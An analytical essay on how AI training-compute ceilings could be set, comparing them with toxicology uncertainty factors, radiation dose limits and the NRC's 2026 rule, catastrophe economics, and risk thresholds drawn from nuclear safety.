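Defenders of compute ceilings could point out that toxicologists also began with a guess. In 1954, Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that regulators divide the safe animal dose by 100. They meant this to cover differences between species, differences between people, and food additives that strengthen one another's effects, but they did not test the number. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) calls it arbitrary and reports that an international committee on food additives accepted it in 1957 "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary".

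The evidence came later, when Dourson and Stara of the US Environmental Protection Agency collected other toxicologists' measurements and checked each factor of ten separately.

To check the factor of ten for differences between individuals, they used 490 measurements of how steeply deaths among laboratory rats rise with dose. They calculated how much to reduce a dose that kills half the rats so that it kills only the most sensitive, about one in 700. The dose must be divided by 10^(3/s), where s is the slope of the dose–response line. This factor is 2.4 at the average slope of 7.8 and 10 at a slope of 3. About 92% of the slopes were steeper than 3, so a factor of ten was enough for those chemicals.

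Dourson and Stara called this support indirect, because the data concern deaths rather than milder injuries and laboratory rats vary less than people do. They estimated from other studies that human sensitivity might vary 18- to 30-fold, in which case a factor of ten would be too small.

Regulators often apply another factor of ten when a study was short. Dourson and Stara had 52 comparisons relevant to this factor, each between a study of about three months and one of two years, in rats or dogs. In more than half, the lowest harmful or highest harmless dose fell by a factor of two or less in the longer study, and in 96% it fell by a factor of less than ten.

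The factor of ten for differences between animals and people had weaker support. If equal doses per unit of body surface do equal harm, the factor is the cube root of the ratio of body weights, which is about 6 for a 0.33-kilogram rat and a 70-kilogram person. Direct comparisons varied widely. People were between 2.5 and 152 times as sensitive as rats to a set of metallic poisons, with an average of about 12. For six pesticides, the range was 1.9 to 100 and the average was about 11.

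Martin and colleagues warn against overestimating the safety these numbers provide. They argue that the factors describe adequate protection rather than the worst case, and that nobody can tell whether the resulting limits achieve the protection regulators usually have in mind, at most one extra case in 100,000 people. They could make this criticism only because researchers had measured how animals and people differ, but a critic of the margin in a compute ceiling has no comparable measurements.

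### Reasoning up instead of down

Dose regulators start with observed harm and use it to estimate the risk from smaller doses. If 100 mSv adds about half a percentage point to a person's chance of fatal cancer, then 1 mSv adds no more than that, provided that a smaller dose is never worse than a larger one. This bound is crude, but it requires no other assumption about the shape of the dose–response curve. A dose of zero adds no risk. Scientists who disagree about low doses therefore disagree about how risk rises between zero and the doses at which harm has been observed.

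Drafters of compute ceilings have only the lower point. Suppose that developers have trained many models at 10^25 FLOP without catastrophe, and that risk rises with compute when methods stay the same. Drafters can then infer that models at 10^24 are at least as safe and that models at 10^27 are at least as dangerous, but not how much more dangerous. The record is consistent with a risk curve that stays near zero up to 10^30 FLOP and with one that rises steeply just above the largest run so far.

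If every rat stayed healthy, even at the highest dose, a toxicologist would usually repeat the study at higher doses until some fell ill. Under the guidelines for such studies, the top dose should generally cause some toxicity unless it is already very high. The AI equivalent would be to train larger models until one caused a catastrophe, which is what a ceiling is meant to prevent.

### How much a clean record proves

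A drafter could still treat the largest training run without a catastrophe as a "no-observed-effect level" and try to put an upper bound on the risk. Suppose developers complete 100 runs and none leads to a catastrophe. If every run had the same independent chance p of causing one, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.03, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk per run is about 3%.

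Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper bound on the risk per run. For the roughly 30 models above 10^25 FLOP that MIRI counted by 2025, the bound is about 10%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, and even that would be a high risk per run if the harm were a global catastrophe.

The calculation also assumes that future runs resemble past ones, but developers usually train each new model with more compute and newer methods. A hundred clean runs at 10^25 FLOP are good evidence about another run of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about the first run at 10^26. The runs also aren't independent. If all 100 models share a dangerous tendency that appears only at higher capability, they are closer to one observation than to 100.

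The Life Span Study took decades to produce its results because many cancers appear long after exposure. A model whose parameters are public can likewise do harm years after its developer trained it, so nobody yet knows how much harm the newest models will do. And if the feared event would kill everyone, any record that people can still read will contain no such event, however high the risk was.

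Toxicologists face a milder version of the same problem. Martin and colleagues cite cases in which undetected effects at the no-observed-adverse-effect level could be as large as 25%. The benchmark dose partly corrects for this, but toxicologists can calculate it only from a study in which some dose caused harm.

An AI regulator could look for lesser harms instead, as toxicologists look for changes in the liver before any animal dies. The AI security incidents of 2026 would count as observed effects. Even if their frequency rises with training compute, the regulator would still need to know how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe, and nobody has a basis for estimating that ratio.

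### When the danger level is unknown

Suppose a training run causes a catastrophe if and only if its compute exceeds some danger level, and that this level is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^24 and 10^30 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. The range contains six tenfold steps, so the chance that the danger level lies between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP is 1/6.

If developers reach 10^27 without a catastrophe, they have ruled out three of the six steps. The danger level must lie in one of the other three, so the next step has a 1/3 chance of crossing it. From any starting point 10^k in the range, the chance is 1/(30 − k). Each success therefore raises the chance that the next step crosses the danger level, although people usually find a run of successes reassuring.

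That result depends on the assumption that the danger level lies below 10^30. If someone instead believes that every tenfold step carries the same 1/6 chance of catastrophe, however far developers go, a clean record doesn't change their estimate for the next step. A third person might give even odds to two possibilities: that no amount of compute is catastrophic, or that each tenfold step carries a 1/3 chance of catastrophe. Their chance for the first step is again 1/6. After three clean steps, the probability of the dangerous possibility has fallen from 1/2 to 8/35, and the chance for the next step is a third of that, about 1/13.

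| Belief before the first step | Chance for 10^24 to 10^25 | Chance for 10^27 to 10^28 after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Danger level equally likely anywhere from 10^24 to 10^30 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Same chance at every step, without an upper end | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Even odds of no danger at all or 1/3 at every step | 1/6 | about 1/13 |

The three people start with the same estimate and see the same record, but end up more than fourfold apart. Further runs at 10^24 or 10^25 would not settle their disagreement, because all three already expect those runs to be safe. To settle it, they would need evidence about what larger models can do, gathered without training those models.

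This picture is simplified because a real danger level would depend on the model's methods, access and safeguards as well as its compute. But it shows why "we have been fine so far" cannot settle where a ceiling belongs. It also doesn't show that the next step is too risky, because the 1/3 depends on the chosen range. If the range ended at 10^40 instead of 10^30, the chance after reaching 10^27 safely would be 1/13.

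### MIRI's case for 10^24

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* answers the question of how high a ceiling would be too high with "Unfortunately, nobody knows." It adds that nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence or an AI system that could do AI research by itself.

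MIRI therefore argues that setting the ceiling too high, which could allow a catastrophe, would be worse than setting it too low, which would sacrifice a great deal of value. It thinks the danger might be near because AI companies say they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help a novice make biological or chemical weapons, and because there is anecdotal evidence that AI is speeding up AI development inside the companies. Since MIRI doesn't know how far above today's best models the unacceptable level lies, it prefers to keep new models below today's best.

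It calls the result a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the data and methods that exist when the agreement starts. Inspectors would not monitor training below 10^22 FLOP, so there is a second gamble that secret research into better methods would not make even that amount sufficient.

Some of MIRI's practical considerations conflict. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips, which would favour a higher ceiling, but MIRI gave this little weight. It expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and better methods will by then have made a given amount of compute more productive, which favours a lower ceiling. It also wanted the monitoring threshold to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. These considerations do not show that the ceiling should be 10^24 rather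 than, say, 3 × 10^23 or 5 × 10^24, and MIRI says it is not committed to the number.

How the ceiling's margin compares with a toxicologist's factor of 100 depends on the model one starts from. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, the near-frontier models that MIRI uses for comparison, were trained with only four or five times as much compute as the ceiling allows. The 30 or so models above 10^25 FLOP used more than ten times as much as it allows. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the level of California's trigger, would use exactly 100 times as much.

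MIRI's margin at 10^26 matches the toxicologist's factor of 100 only by coincidence. The toxicologist's factor covers two differences that researchers have at least partly measured. MIRI's margin must cover better training data, better algorithms, unexpected uses of a model and hidden clusters of chips. MIRI names most of these but doesn't calculate the margin from an estimate of any of them.

The missing dose–response data are less of a problem, though, for MIRI's low figure than for Aguirre's. Developers have already trained many models above 10^24 FLOP, so a ceiling there stays within the range they have explored, at least for the methods used so far, and nobody has to extrapolate from smaller runs. Aguirre's 10^27 was above every known run when he proposed it.

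The drawback is that MIRI's ceiling would ban runs of a kind that have done no catastrophic harm so far. A chemical company that thinks a limit is too strict can pay for a larger or longer study, and Martin and colleagues want regulation to encourage this. A developer who thinks 10^24 is too strict could not legally train a larger model to prove it unless the treaty's governing body raised the ceiling or made an exception. MIRI's draft includes possible exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

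### Possible substitutes for dose–response data

Scaling laws are the one established method of extrapolating from small training runs to larger ones. Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, estimated in 2020 that a tenfold increase in compute cut a language model's loss by about 11%. A company can train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

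A treaty body, however, needs to predict danger. MIRI points out that a loss figure is meaningless until someone links it to real abilities. One approach estimates how much text a judge would need to read before telling the model's writing from a person's. Another correlates loss or compute with scores on standard tests, which then have to match performance outside the test. The curves also hold only if algorithms and data quality stay the same. MIRI suggests that solid predictions might become possible if a halt had effectively stopped progress in both, so the method would work best after the ceiling was already in place.

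Capability evaluations test a finished model instead of predicting what it will be able to do. For example, researchers have built a simulated company network that an AI agent can break into only by completing 32 steps. A regulator could run models of different sizes through such a test and plot their scores against training compute. This would be the closest available thing to a dose–response curve, but the response would be a score rather than an injury. MIRI also warns that the scores may be unreliable, because testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability and results may not carry over to the outside world. If testers underestimate a model's ability, the resulting ceiling will be too high.

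A randomized trial in biology comes closer to measuring an effect on people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They assigned some participants to use AI models and the internet, and the others to use only the internet.

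Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55% of the control group), though that difference could also have been chance. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

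Of all the substitutes, the trial is the most like a toxicology study in design, with a treated group and a control. But it tested only one "dose", access to the models of mid-2025. To learn anything about a compute ceiling, researchers would have to repeat it with several models that differed mainly in training compute. They would also need many more participants, since the main comparison was based on only nine successes. Even then they would be measuring progress at a laboratory bench, and an attacker would still have to obtain a dangerous virus and release it.

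Risk modellers try to fill in those later steps with explicit estimates. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from each kind of attack as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

They make the same calculation with and without AI, and take the difference as the harm that AI adds. They then multiply that harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public online service, is less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 if the developer publishes the parameters.

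The chance that an attack with several stages succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage, so small improvements compound. If an attack has five stages and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raised each stage to 90%, it would succeed 59% of the time.

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased attempts by 10% and the success rate by 5%, expected harm would rise by 15.5%. That is about $78 billion a year, but it could be anywhere from $15.5 billion to $155 billion across that interval, before counting the uncertainty about AI's effect. They chose the attack volumes, success rates and release multipliers as illustrations, and would like later versions to draw on structured interviews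 with experts, incident records and better tests.

When they applied the same method to biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they gave up on expected harm and proposed a threshold based on how fast AI progresses. Their framework is useful for identifying which quantities to measure. It doesn't yield a compute ceiling, because it starts from a model's abilities and its equation has no term for training compute.

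### The reply from radiation

A defender of compute ceilings can answer that radiation law also restricts doses at which nobody has observed harm. This is true of the 1 mSv limit for the public. According to ICRP's summary of the evidence, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quotes, cancer risk in the Life Span Study is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays (about 100 mSv for gamma rays), and below that random variation increasingly hides any effect.

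Small increases in cancer deaths are hard to detect because ordinary cancers are so common. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (those other than blood cancers). At an added risk of 5 percentage points per sievert, 100 mSv would raise that to 20.5%, and a study would need about 100,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A dose of 1 mSv would raise it to 20.005%. Because the increase is 100 times smaller, the study would need 10,000 times as many people, or about a billion in each group.

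Radiation regulators therefore extrapolate from a measured slope, and the dispute is about how the line continues towards zero dose. A single dose of 1 mSv adds about a one in 20,000 chance of fatal cancer if LNT is right, and no risk if there is a safe threshold above 1 mSv. Some scientists think low doses are beneficial, though the NRC rejected that as a basis for regulation in 2021. Studies of nuclear workers have reduced the uncertainty by finding a raised cancer risk among people with cumulative doses below about 100 milligrays. By comparison, the possible harm from a training run of 10^27 FLOP ranges from none to a global catastrophe.

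In 2026 the NRC had to defend its extrapolation against political pressure. The executive order of May 2025 had called the agency's reliance on LNT and ALARA unsound and directed it to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which an operator need not reduce exposure further. The NRC published its proposed rule on 15 July 2026.

The NRC kept the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. It acknowledged that cells repair damaged DNA and that this complicates a straight-line relationship between dose and risk, but it found no alternative model ready for use and no scientific consensus on a safe threshold for cancer. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that if such a threshold exists, it is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the yearly limit for American workers. So the NRC declined to adopt a pass-or-fail system in which any dose below the limit would count as safe.

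The NRC did propose to drop ALARA. In its view, companies and inspectors had neglected the word "reasonably" and pursued ever smaller doses whatever the cost. It would replace ALARA with a "graded approach" in which an employer's duties grow as doses approach the limit. According to the law-firm summary in Mondaq (2026), employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor those who might receive more than 5 mSv, as they already must. A company could ignore projected doses to the public below 0.25 mSv a year. Above that, it could compare the cost of further protection with the benefit.

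The ordinary limits would stay at 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public, but with new exceptions. A worker could receive up to 100 mSv in one year if the total over five years stayed within 250 mSv. Companies could also apply for higher limits for the public case by case.

Supporters of abandoning ALARA say that "reasonable" gave companies no point at which to stop reducing doses. In NPR's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), carried by WXXI News, NRC chairman Ho Nieh compares ALARA to a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule that drivers must go as slowly as reasonably achievable. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, also prefers a numerical limit. She would accept 100 mSv in an occasional year, but not in every year of her working life. *NRC Affirms Science Behind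 Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports an earlier complaint by the American Nuclear Society that companies were minimising doses instead of weighing costs against benefits.

Critics fear that doses will rise towards the limits. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told NPR that ALARA gave companies an incentive to keep protecting people, and that the NRC's own model implies harm at low doses. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) gives the example of radioactive wastewater from power plants, for which the current objective is at most 0.03 mSv a year, while the new rule would require action only at 0.25 mSv. David Richardson, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Pappas that a worker who received 50 mSv every year of a career would add about 20 percentage points to their lifetime cancer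 risk under the linear model. The 50 mSv limit is already law, so his objection is partly to the existing rules, but until now ALARA has required employers to keep doses below that limit where they reasonably can.

*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA and that the NRC expected to finish its own rule within months. Public comments on the NRC's proposal closed on 31 August. In November, the NRC completed a different rule under the same executive order, on contested licensing hearings (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026), but it appears not to have issued the final radiation rule by early December 2026.

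Even without ALARA, the proposed system depends on the slope LNT supplies. The NRC considers $5,200 a reasonable amount to spend on preventing one person-rem, which is 10 mSv to one person or 1 mSv to each of ten. That is $520,000 per person-sievert, or about $10.4 million per fatal cancer prevented if the risk is 5% per sievert. If a shield would save ten workers 8 mSv each per year, the employer should be willing to pay up to $41,600 a year for it. Nobody could write a similar rule for compute, because there is no estimate of how much risk the world avoids when a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26.

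The measurements also gave the NRC grounds to refuse part of what the president wanted, because it could reply to his order's invitation to declare a safe dose that the cancer data did not support one. Officials defending a compute ceiling of 10^24 against a government that wanted 10^27 could appeal to caution, as MIRI does, but neither side would have a measurement to cite.

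## A catastrophe may allow no correction after the first error

In 1977 the ICRP estimated that a sievert of radiation added about a 1.25% chance of fatal cancer, and it recommended that workers receive no more than 50 mSv a year. The estimate was too low. By 1990, researchers had followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for longer and recalculated their doses. The ICRP raised its estimate for workers to about 4% per sievert, then cut the recommended limit to its present average of 20 mSv a year.

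Suppose 10,000 workers had each received the full 50 mSv in one year under the old limit, for a total of 500 person-sieverts. ICRP would have expected about 6 fatal cancers from that dose using its old risk estimate and 20 using the new one. The old estimate was too low by about 14 deaths for every year that such a workforce spent at the limit, and the correction came too late for anyone whose cancer had already begun. The other workers and the researchers survived the mistake and could lower the limit, but a compute ceiling set too high might leave no one able to lower it.

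### Two risks with the same expected toll

Under the newer limit, 10,000 workers who each receive 20 mSv accumulate 200 person-sieverts. At a risk of 4% per sievert, about 8 of them will die of a cancer that the radiation caused. The workers' cancers are almost independent of one another, so the number of deaths has a standard deviation of √8, or nearly 3, and will almost always lie between 2 and 14.

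Those 8 deaths would be undetectable among the roughly 2,000 cancer deaths expected in the group anyway, so researchers pool data from many workplaces. If 300,000 workers each accumulated 100 mSv over their careers, the same risk figure would predict 1,200 extra deaths on top of about 60,000 ordinary ones. Chance variation in the ordinary deaths would be only about 220, so researchers could detect the excess. If the true risk were 8% per sievert, they would find about 2,400 extra deaths and know that the limit was too high.

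A one-in-a-billion chance that a single event kills all 8 billion people also means 8 expected deaths, but it differs from the workers' risk in almost every other way.

| | 10,000 workers at 20 mSv each | One-in-a-billion chance of 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8 | 8 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 250,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | about 0.03% | 99.9999999% |
| Expected deaths if the risk is really 1,000 times higher | 8,000 | 8,000 |
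| What people would probably observe in that case | Most of the workforce dying of cancer | Nothing |

A 1,000-fold error in the cancer estimate would be impossible to miss. The same error in the catastrophe estimate would almost certainly go unnoticed, because a one-in-a-million event usually doesn't happen either, and if it did, nobody would be left to use the data.

Ordinary cost–benefit analysis treats the two risks alike. At the $10.4 million per prevented death implied by the NRC's figures, society should pay up to about $83 million to remove either of them. Many people would object that the end of humanity also prevents all later generations from existing. But even someone who cares only about expected deaths has a reason to treat the risks differently, because the estimate of 8 expected deaths is much less trustworthy for the second risk. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that the chance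 is one in a billion and gives a 1% probability to its being one in a million. The expected toll is then 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 8,000, or about 88 deaths. This small doubt makes the expected toll eleven times as large, and no study of past cases can remove it.

### How the risk adds up over many training runs

Society usually takes a risk of this kind more than once. If each large training run carried an independent 1% chance of a global catastrophe, the chance of completing 50 runs without one would be 0.99^50, or about 60%, and the chance of completing 100 would be about 37%. To keep the total risk over 50 runs to 1%, a regulator would have to limit the risk from each run to about one in 5,000.

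A ceiling on the size of a single run does not limit this total, because developers can train any number of models just below the ceiling. Under radiation limits, by contrast, an employer adds up a worker's doses over the year and has to keep the sum below the limit, however many jobs produced it.

The 60% figure assumes that the runs are independent, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose instead that the 1% risk reflects uncertainty about something all the runs share, so that there is a 99% chance that no model of this kind is dangerous and a 1% chance that every one is. The chance of getting through all 50 runs safely would then be 99%. The truth probably lies between these cases. A ceiling moves it closer to the safer case if it keeps developers repeating familiar runs instead of trying larger ones, and the more it does so, the closer it gets.

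### Cost–benefit analysis when the worst case has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman made a version of this argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that doubt about the probability of extreme outcomes can outweigh everything else in a cost–benefit calculation.

He starts from the common assumption that a loss hurts more the poorer people already are. In his numerical examples, the utility of consumption C is −1/C plus a constant. A fall in consumption from 1 to 1/2 lowers utility by one unit, a fall from 1/2 to 1/4 lowers it by two, and the loss doubles with every further halving. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of known width, the probability of each further halving eventually shrinks faster than the loss grows. An analyst can then ignore the far end of the curve, known as the tail.

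But the analyst has to estimate the width from a finite number of observations. Allowing for error in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which has a "fat" tail, meaning that probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme. The loss from each further halving now grows faster than its probability falls, so the expected loss is infinite. With more observations, the distribution stays close to the bell curve until further out in the tail, but the expected loss is still infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

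Nobody can plan with an infinite cost, so Weitzman gave the end of civilisation a very large but finite one. He used a parameter, λ, for the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. Studies of how much people pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a λ of about 100 times yearly consumption for an individual. He thought the value for civilisation should be much higher. With his utility function, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of catastrophe works out as

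share = λq / (1 + λq).

Weitzman reports a share of 83% for a λ of 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. With the same chance, the share would be 33% if λ were 100 and 98% if λ were 10,000. With a λ of 1,000 and a one-in-a-billion chance, it would be a millionth. The calculation can therefore justify almost any sacrifice or almost none, depending on λ and the chance of catastrophe, and nobody has measured either.

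Weitzman concluded that analysts who leave out the tail should have to explain why it doesn't matter. He listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible disasters on this scale, though he found climate change more worrying. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. No comparable frequency exists for advanced AI, so by that standard it belongs with climate change. But Weitzman also asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and said he didn't know the full answer. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

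The Yale economist William Nordhaus thought Weitzman had claimed too much. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), he replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and that no universal rule determines when benefit–cost analysis applies. He had given detailed reasons in a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010). If utility fell without limit, he pointed out, society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 10^−1,000,000. Real societies accept a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it would itself be ruinous. This is a good objection to the infinite version of the theorem but has less force against the version with a finite λ.

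Nordhaus also tested whether the tail is as fat as the theorem requires. He examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Large falls were common, but the very largest were too rare to produce an infinite expected cost unless people were much more averse to risk than economists usually find. This evidence is of little help with AI, because every slump in his data left survivors and trading partners who could rebuild, so the data cannot show how likely a disaster without survivors is.

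His remark about policy bears more directly on compute ceilings. Weitzman's theorem includes an outcome but no policy. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they are equally likely whatever a government does, so they shouldn't affect its decision. A compute ceiling is therefore valuable only to the extent that it reduces the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 0.5% with or without a ceiling, the ceiling is worth nothing, even with a λ of 10,000.

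Nordhaus also suggests a way to tell whether extreme cases dominate a decision. Suppose planners are deciding how far from a fault line people must build. Planning for the worst earthquake in a hundred years might give a distance of 100 metres. They then repeat the analysis for the worst earthquake in a thousand years, ten thousand years and so on. If the distance levels off, they have an answer, but if it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, no distance is large enough.

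Caution alone gives a drafter no reason to stop lowering a compute ceiling before it reaches zero. A drafter who worries that 10^25 FLOP might be catastrophic chooses 10^24, but someone can always imagine a more remote case in which 10^24 would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and then one in which 10^23 would be. To justify stopping above zero, the drafter needs some estimate of how unlikely these cases are, or of what people would lose with each reduction. MIRI stops at 10^24 because it also weighs the value of the AI that people would lose.

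### The cost of a ceiling that is too low

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had made a similar complaint about the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he rejected the strongest version as "literally paralyzing" because regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option.

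Three years later, Sunstein (2006) defended a narrower version in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, arguing for precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He argued this partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and because politicians tend to delay precautions when the costs come now and the benefits much later. He also distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty, where nobody can assign them.

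Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommended that when harm cannot be undone, regulators accept a loss now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later, which he described as buying an "option". A compute ceiling fits this description fairly well. A treaty body that holds training at 10^24 FLOP can raise the ceiling if it later learns that 10^26 is safe, but if it allows 10^26 first and this turns out to be a mistake, it may have no chance to correct it.

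A compute ceiling could itself lead to many deaths by delaying medical advances. Suppose those advances would have saved 100,000 lives a year. To break even on expected deaths, the ceiling would have to cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by at least one in 80,000. If the advances would have saved a million lives a year, the cut would have to be at least one in 8,000. Someone who thinks each large training run carries a 1% risk of catastrophe would readily accept the ceiling in either case, while someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion would reject it in both. The medical losses are as hard to verify as the risk of catastrophe, because nobody can count the patients a model would have saved if it had been trained.

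A low ceiling might also increase other catastrophic risks. For example, if more capable AI would help people stop a deadly pandemic, then forbidding it also has a fat tail of possible harms, and the dismal theorem gives no reason to count only one tail. Drafters can reduce this problem by exempting narrow medical systems, as MIRI's draft allows, but they can only write exemptions for benefits they foresee.

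The case for setting the ceiling too low rather than too high depends mainly on which losses society could recover. The technology would still be available after a delay, although the deaths of people waiting for it could not be reversed. This argument assumes that the treaty body would raise the ceiling when the evidence changed. Governments used to a low limit might keep it indefinitely, and much of what they had given up to keep the option of proceeding later would then be wasted.

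### How nuclear regulators limit accidents

Dose limits apply to exposures that an operator expects and can plan for, so they are not the main protection against a reactor accident. A power plant can keep its neighbours' doses far below 1 mSv a year for decades and then have a core meltdown in a single night. ICRP uses a separate category, "potential exposure", for doses that people would receive only if equipment failed or someone made a mistake.

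For potential exposures, such as accidents, ICRP recommends restricting the probability of death as well as the dose. Its general figures for the yearly chance of death are 2 in 10,000 for a worker and 1 in 100,000 for a member of the public. The worker figure equals the cancer risk from 5 mSv at 4% per sievert. ICRP can put accidents and routine exposure on a common scale only because it can convert a dose into a chance of death.

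Reactor regulators also set targets for the plant itself. The main American benchmarks are frequencies of no more than one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000 reactor-years. The second frequency is lower because a damaged core does little harm outside the plant as long as the containment building holds.

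Engineers estimate these frequencies by listing the ways an accident could develop and multiplying the probabilities along each path. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 30 years, its emergency generators fail in 1 of every 1,000 such outages, and the crew then has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to restore power before the batteries run out. This path leads to core damage with a frequency of 1/30 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or about 1 in 300,000 per year. The engineers add up the frequencies of all the paths they can identify and compare the total with the target. They know how often generators fail to start because plants test them regularly.

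The method has produced seriously wrong estimates. Power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, so a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would have produced about two accidents. Five reactors suffered severe core damage at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone, or about one for every 4,000 reactor-years. At Fukushima the tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators together, which invalidated any calculation that treated their failures as independent. American regulators afterwards required plants to keep portable pumps and generators as additional backup. Nuclear engineers therefore also learned from disasters, but most of the world survived them.

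Nuclear regulators also learn from smaller events. An NRC programme calculates the chance that an incident at a plant would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. If a plant loses grid power and one generator, and the remaining safeguards would fail once in 1,000 times, the programme assigns the incident a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage. Because such incidents are far more common than accidents, regulators can notice that a type of plant is becoming less safe before any core melts.

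### Probability targets for AI

A target of this kind would suit AI catastrophes better than a dose limit, because it applies to events that have not happened and does not require a smooth relation between an amount and a harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examined how AI developers and regulators might use such targets. They call them risk thresholds and define them as limits on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm.

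Many other industries have numerical limits on risk. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many regulators use the one-in-a-million figure for individuals. There is much less agreement about accidents that kill many people at once. For 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million down to one in 100 billion.

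Neither kind of figure is easy to apply to a global catastrophe. If humanity had a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction, each person's risk would meet the common standard for individuals, yet the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. A regulator could instead start from the most lenient figure for 1,000 deaths and reduce it in proportion to the number of deaths. The permitted probability of 8 billion deaths would then be about one in 8 trillion a year, and nobody could demonstrate that any human activity was that safe.

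Koessler and colleagues think AI would need its own weighing of harms against benefits because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. Society would have to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, and whether it would rather stop some harmless activities or permit some dangerous ones. The same choice arises in setting a compute ceiling, but a drafter can leave it unstated by specifying only a number of operations. A drafter who sets a risk threshold has to state what chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

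Koessler and colleagues would use a risk threshold to work out which abilities a model may have. A company or regulator would first choose an acceptable risk, then map the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and finally estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. For biological attacks, that level would depend on how much help the model gives at each stage of making a weapon, how many people would try, and what safeguards they would meet. Koessler and colleagues do not think training compute should decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

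Although some proposals would write risk limits for AI companies into law, Koessler and colleagues advise that for now risk estimates should inform such decisions but not determine them. There have been few incidents to learn from, researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about who might want to attack. A company that must stay below a threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy they discuss is to have a different assessor estimate the risk at each stage of an attack, so that no one can easily steer the final figure.

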